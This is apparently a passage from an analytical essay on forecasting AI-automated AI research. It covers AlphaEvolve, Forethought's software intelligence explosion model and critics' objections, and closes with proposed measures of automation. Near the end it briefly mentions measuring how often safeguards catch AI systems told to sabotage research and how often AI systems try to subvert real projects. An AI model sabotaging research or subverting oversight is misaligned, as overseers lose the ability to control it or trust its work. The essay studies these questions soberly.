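Clark argues that AI may not need radical new ideas to automate its own development, because most progress in the field comes from scaling up a system, finding out what breaks and fixing it. But he thinks some creativity is necessary, which is why he doesn't expect full automation in 2027. He has little evidence on creativity. In one project, mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 Erdős problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. AlphaEvolve would have been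 relevant, but the proofs from later in 2026 are much more direct evidence on his doubt about creativity.

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed scenario, in April 2025, a month before AlphaEvolve came out. It starts from an estimate of when AI will automate the engineering side of research. To forecast what follows, they estimated how long people would take to develop superhuman AI researchers without AI's help, and how much AI would shorten that time. None of these steps requires an example of an AI discovery.

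Journalists have used AlphaEvolve more as an illustration. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article on the dangers of automated AI research, mentions it in one sentence. The article lists it with remarks by OpenAI and Anthropic and figures on how much code AI writes, as signs that companies are trying to automate AI research. It doesn't base a probability or a date on AlphaEvolve.

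The trend in task length rightly carries more weight because it gives a rate. Task length rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours in roughly four years, which is about ten and a half doublings. A forecaster can extend that trend and later measure how far off the prediction was. AlphaEvolve's discoveries don't provide a similar rate, so a forecaster can't use them to tell whether automation is two years away or twenty.

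However, a single figure for task length hides the difference between work that a program can check and work that it can't. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* separates the two in its forecast. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, if the results were easy and cheap to verify and the tasks needed few new ideas. For a 90% success rate, the predicted length was only hours or days. AlphaEvolve's results come from easily verified work, so a forecaster should use them to predict progress on that kind of work before drawing conclusions about anything else.

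### Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion

Forethought, a research organisation, has modelled what might happen if AI systems did all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stayed constant (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Better software would provide more or better automated researchers, who would improve the software further. But the easiest improvements come first, so each new one takes more work.

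They use a simple example to show how these effects compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows. Two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and an unlimited number of them would fit into eight months in this example.

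The tipping point comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson express this with a parameter $r$, the returns to software research, defined as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if $r$ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. The slowing example has an $r$ of about 0.6 and the accelerating one about 1.7. In reality, $r$ would eventually fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits.

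Progress could still be very fast at first, even if it later slows. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement of leading AI systems from all sources, including more and better chips.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extended the model three months after AlphaEvolve's release, without mentioning it. In their version, each doubling of software takes

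$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)}$$

times as long as the one before. The parameter $p$ allows for the fact that twice as many researchers working in parallel don't make progress twice as fast. With their central estimates, 0.3 for $p$ and 1.2 for $r$, each doubling is only about 3% quicker than the last. They get their estimate of $r$ by adjusting a figure from Epoch AI's research on computer vision:

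| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure: efficiency of training image-recognition models, compared with the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further improvements | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers couldn't look for easy gains on ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
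| Returns get worse as software matures | 1.2 |

Each adjustment is a judgement, and most are larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1. Without one of the two increases, and with the other adjustments applied in the same proportions, the result would be about 0.8 or 0.6, depending on which was left out, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance of acceleration. They also estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

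All these results depend on full automation. Davidson and Houlden start from a point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check whether it is safe or to understand what the systems have done. Their model describes what would happen after full automation and does not estimate when a company would reach it.

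### What AlphaEvolve could add to the model

Results like AlphaEvolve's could most naturally inform estimates of the parameter $r$, because it compares improvements in software with the effort put into them. But an estimate based on one success can be absurd. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% in a search that took days. If the search added, say, 0.01% to all the effort Google had ever put into its AI software, dividing the gain by the effort would give an $r$ of about 100. That calculation leaves out all the projects that took effort and improved nothing.

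A useful estimate of $r$ would need a record of every search over several years, including the failures, with the effort each took and the savings it produced. If each further 1% improvement in software took more than about a 1% increase in cumulative effort, $r$ would be below 1. Google may have such records for AlphaEvolve, but its published results don't contain them. Even these records would cover only kernel tuning and similar work, where returns might run out earlier or later than the returns to new training methods.

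AlphaEvolve is also evidence about how much computing power research needs. Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips could turn to improvements that can be tested with little computing power. AlphaEvolve's work on kernels is a good example, because an evaluator can time a kernel in moments. It shows that some improvements of this kind exist, but not how many remain or how large they are.

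AlphaEvolve's results can't support the assumption of full automation, because people chose its problems, built its evaluators and decided what to do with the results. Automating part of the work can still help with the rest, since researchers can move to other tasks. Eth and Davidson calculate that if AI took over 95% of the tasks, people could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%. If AlphaEvolve took over tasks that fill 3% of researchers' time, they would have only about 3% more time for everything else.

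A forecast of a software intelligence explosion needs two probabilities. If full automation by 2030 has a 25% chance, and acceleration afterwards has a 60% chance, the chance of both is 15%. AlphaEvolve gives little reason to change the 60%, but raising the 25% to 29% because of it would bring the chance of both to about 17%.

### Brakes on an intelligence explosion

A shortage of computing power may be the strongest objection to the model. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and thousands of automated researchers would have to share them. Davidson told the magazine Transformer that this shortage was the best reason to hope an explosion would stop fairly early. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, told the magazine that automating research effort alone wouldn't drive enormous progress.

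Davidson and Houlden reduce $r$ from 4 to 3 to account for this, but some critics argue for a much larger reduction. Based on shares of spending, these critics estimate that computing power provides about two-thirds of the input to AI research and labour one-third. If so, $r$ should fall by two-thirds instead of a quarter when computing power stays constant. That would lower Davidson and Houlden's final estimate from 1.2 to about 0.5, well below the threshold. The limit would be stricter still if labour can't substitute for computing power at all, because extra researchers would then add nothing once the chips were fully occupied.

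Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same chips. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. The reply works best for improvements that behave the same way at every scale, and nobody knows how many do.

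Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raises broader objections in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to AI 2027. He warns that rapid benchmark gains look more impressive than they are because AI companies treat the benchmarks as training goals. The companies can't train on the test questions, but they pay for very similar new data. This is a reason to discount some of the trends in Clark's forecast, but not to dismiss them, since many of the tested skills are useful in AI research.

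Lambert's main argument is that AI research takes more than rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as a model's loss or test score, which is where he thinks AI systems are heading. The resulting improvements matter, but they aren't the kind of idea that led people to build GPT-3 or the first reasoning models. In his experience, much of the important work consists of examining data and following intuitions. When he and his colleagues trained Tülu 3, a small set of instruction-following examples unexpectedly improved the model's mathematics. He considers this a lucky find that no one could have reached by gradually improving a score.

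He also doubts that companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of computing power when it is so scarce. He argues that if research really sped up further research, companies would use a growing share of their chips for research instead of serving customers, but he expected that share to shrink.

In a comment on the essay, a reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely pointed out that AI 2027 doesn't predict huge gains from automated coding alone. It estimates that superhuman coders would make AI research about five times as fast; the reader's own estimate was three times. The larger gains come later, from AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. The disagreement is therefore about how long it would take to get from superhuman coders to that kind of AI. The reader estimated that people without AI's help would need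 3 to 10 years rather than 30, since they took only about ten to get from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to GPT-4.

The reader also suggested training AI to have better research judgement by rewarding it for insights that improve performance in small experiments, or for correctly predicting the results of training runs. The price of running a model at a given level of ability was falling by a factor of 9 to 40 each year, so faster progress could soon make up for the computing power it used. But the reader conceded that companies' reluctance to use all their computer chips for research was some evidence about the returns.

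AlphaEvolve does little to settle this argument, because both sides would have expected it. It works by trial and error on a narrow signal, which Lambert already thought AI could do well. But it weakens one of his supporting points, the popular question of why language models had made no discoveries despite having so much human knowledge in memory. AlphaEvolve was a partial answer, coming within weeks of AI 2027's publication, and the proofs of 2026 were a much fuller one. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress also counts against his prediction of no obvious acceleration.

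A lack of information about the world could also slow progress. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that AI will need real-world data that it can't obtain by reasoning, and Erdil agrees. Davidson told Transformer that he was less sure this would slow AI research, because AI companies produce the relevant data whenever their own researchers work. His argument applies much better to research on AI software than to medicine or business.

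### A trend with two points

Some people argue that AlphaEvolve's improvement on FunSearch matters more than what it found. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples from the language model, where FunSearch needed millions, and it did better with a stronger model. If this continues, later models should find more with fewer samples.

The direction of the trend is believable, but two systems are too few to estimate its speed. A straight line passes through any two points, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the trend is real. The number of samples fell about a thousandfold in 17 months, from millions to thousands. Another such reduction would leave a handful of samples per discovery by late 2026, and a third would leave less than one, which is impossible. A forecaster would need at least a third system to see whether the improvement was speeding up or levelling off.

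The two points aren't directly comparable either, because AlphaEvolve can use much more computing power to test each candidate. FunSearch allowed up to 20 minutes on one processor, so testing a million candidates would take at most about 330,000 processor-hours. Testing 5,000 AlphaEvolve candidates could take 500,000 compute-hours. These are upper limits, not records of actual use, but they show that a search could use far fewer samples without using less computing power overall. The systems also worked on different problems, edited different amounts of code and gave the language model different information.

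The comparison between models within AlphaEvolve is better evidence that stronger models help, because Novikov and colleagues kept the task the same. But it covers only two settings, so it can't show how much the next model will help or whether the benefit shrinks as models improve.

A more informative experiment would run several generations of models on the same problems, with the same evaluators and the same budget. A forecaster could then plot the success rate against each model's release date or general ability. The problems would have to be new to all the models, since the training data of later models may include earlier solutions. They would also need to vary in difficulty, because even a better model can't improve on a known solution that is already optimal.

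The AI proofs of 2026 only modestly support extending this particular trend, because most people who follow AI expected models to improve, and the successful models used different methods.

### Measures that would inform a forecast more directly

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. Ten of them bear on the extent of automation or the pace of progress:

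| Measure | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | whether AI could do the work | real research has vaguer goals |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | whether people still improve the results | expensive, and depends on the people's skill |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of performance | the pace of software progress | doesn't show the cause |
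| Staff surveys | which tasks AI speeds up | people misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's part in major decisions | whether AI is taking over judgement as well as coding | staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | a shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI | time spent isn't output |
| Number and performance of researchers | whether companies need fewer people | hiring also depends on money and strategy |
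| How companies divide their computing power | growth in the use of AI researchers inside the company | companies keep it secret |
| Computing's share of research spending | machines replacing labour | larger training runs also raise it |
| What AI may do without human approval | how much companies rely on AI | practice may differ from the rules |

The other four concern human oversight. They cover how often a company's safeguards catch an AI system instructed to sabotage research, how models behave in tests for misalignment, how many defects remain in AI systems' work after different levels of review, and how often AI systems try to subvert real projects.

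Several of these measures would help settle disputes about the forecasts. A company could estimate $r$ much better by combining data on the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance with records of its researchers and experiments. Figures on how companies divide their computing power would test Lambert's prediction that serving customers would take a growing share. Trials with mixed teams could show when human researchers stop adding anything, which is close to where Forethought's model starts.

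Measures of AI's part in major decisions would be especially valuable because they cover the work that AlphaEvolve leaves to people. Whenever a company launches a large training run or divides computing power among its teams, Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation they adopted. They cite some early evidence that AI can contribute to such decisions, a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and sometimes outperformed human experts. Agreeing with experts about which proposal is better is a different skill, and most models in the TASTE study did little better than chance at it.

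Some of the measures would be easy to collect. AI companies already track their spending on staff and computing, and outsiders can estimate researcher numbers from public sources. Other measures would reveal commercial secrets, so Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside auditors would have to check the figures, because a company that feared regulation might understate how much it had automated.

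Even good measures could give little warning. Most record automation that has already happened, and the number of researchers could stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete, because people become more valuable in the tasks that AI can't yet do. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might automate nearly every task but see little acceleration because one human task, such as setting the direction of research, still limits the pace. Automating that last task could then greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measures.
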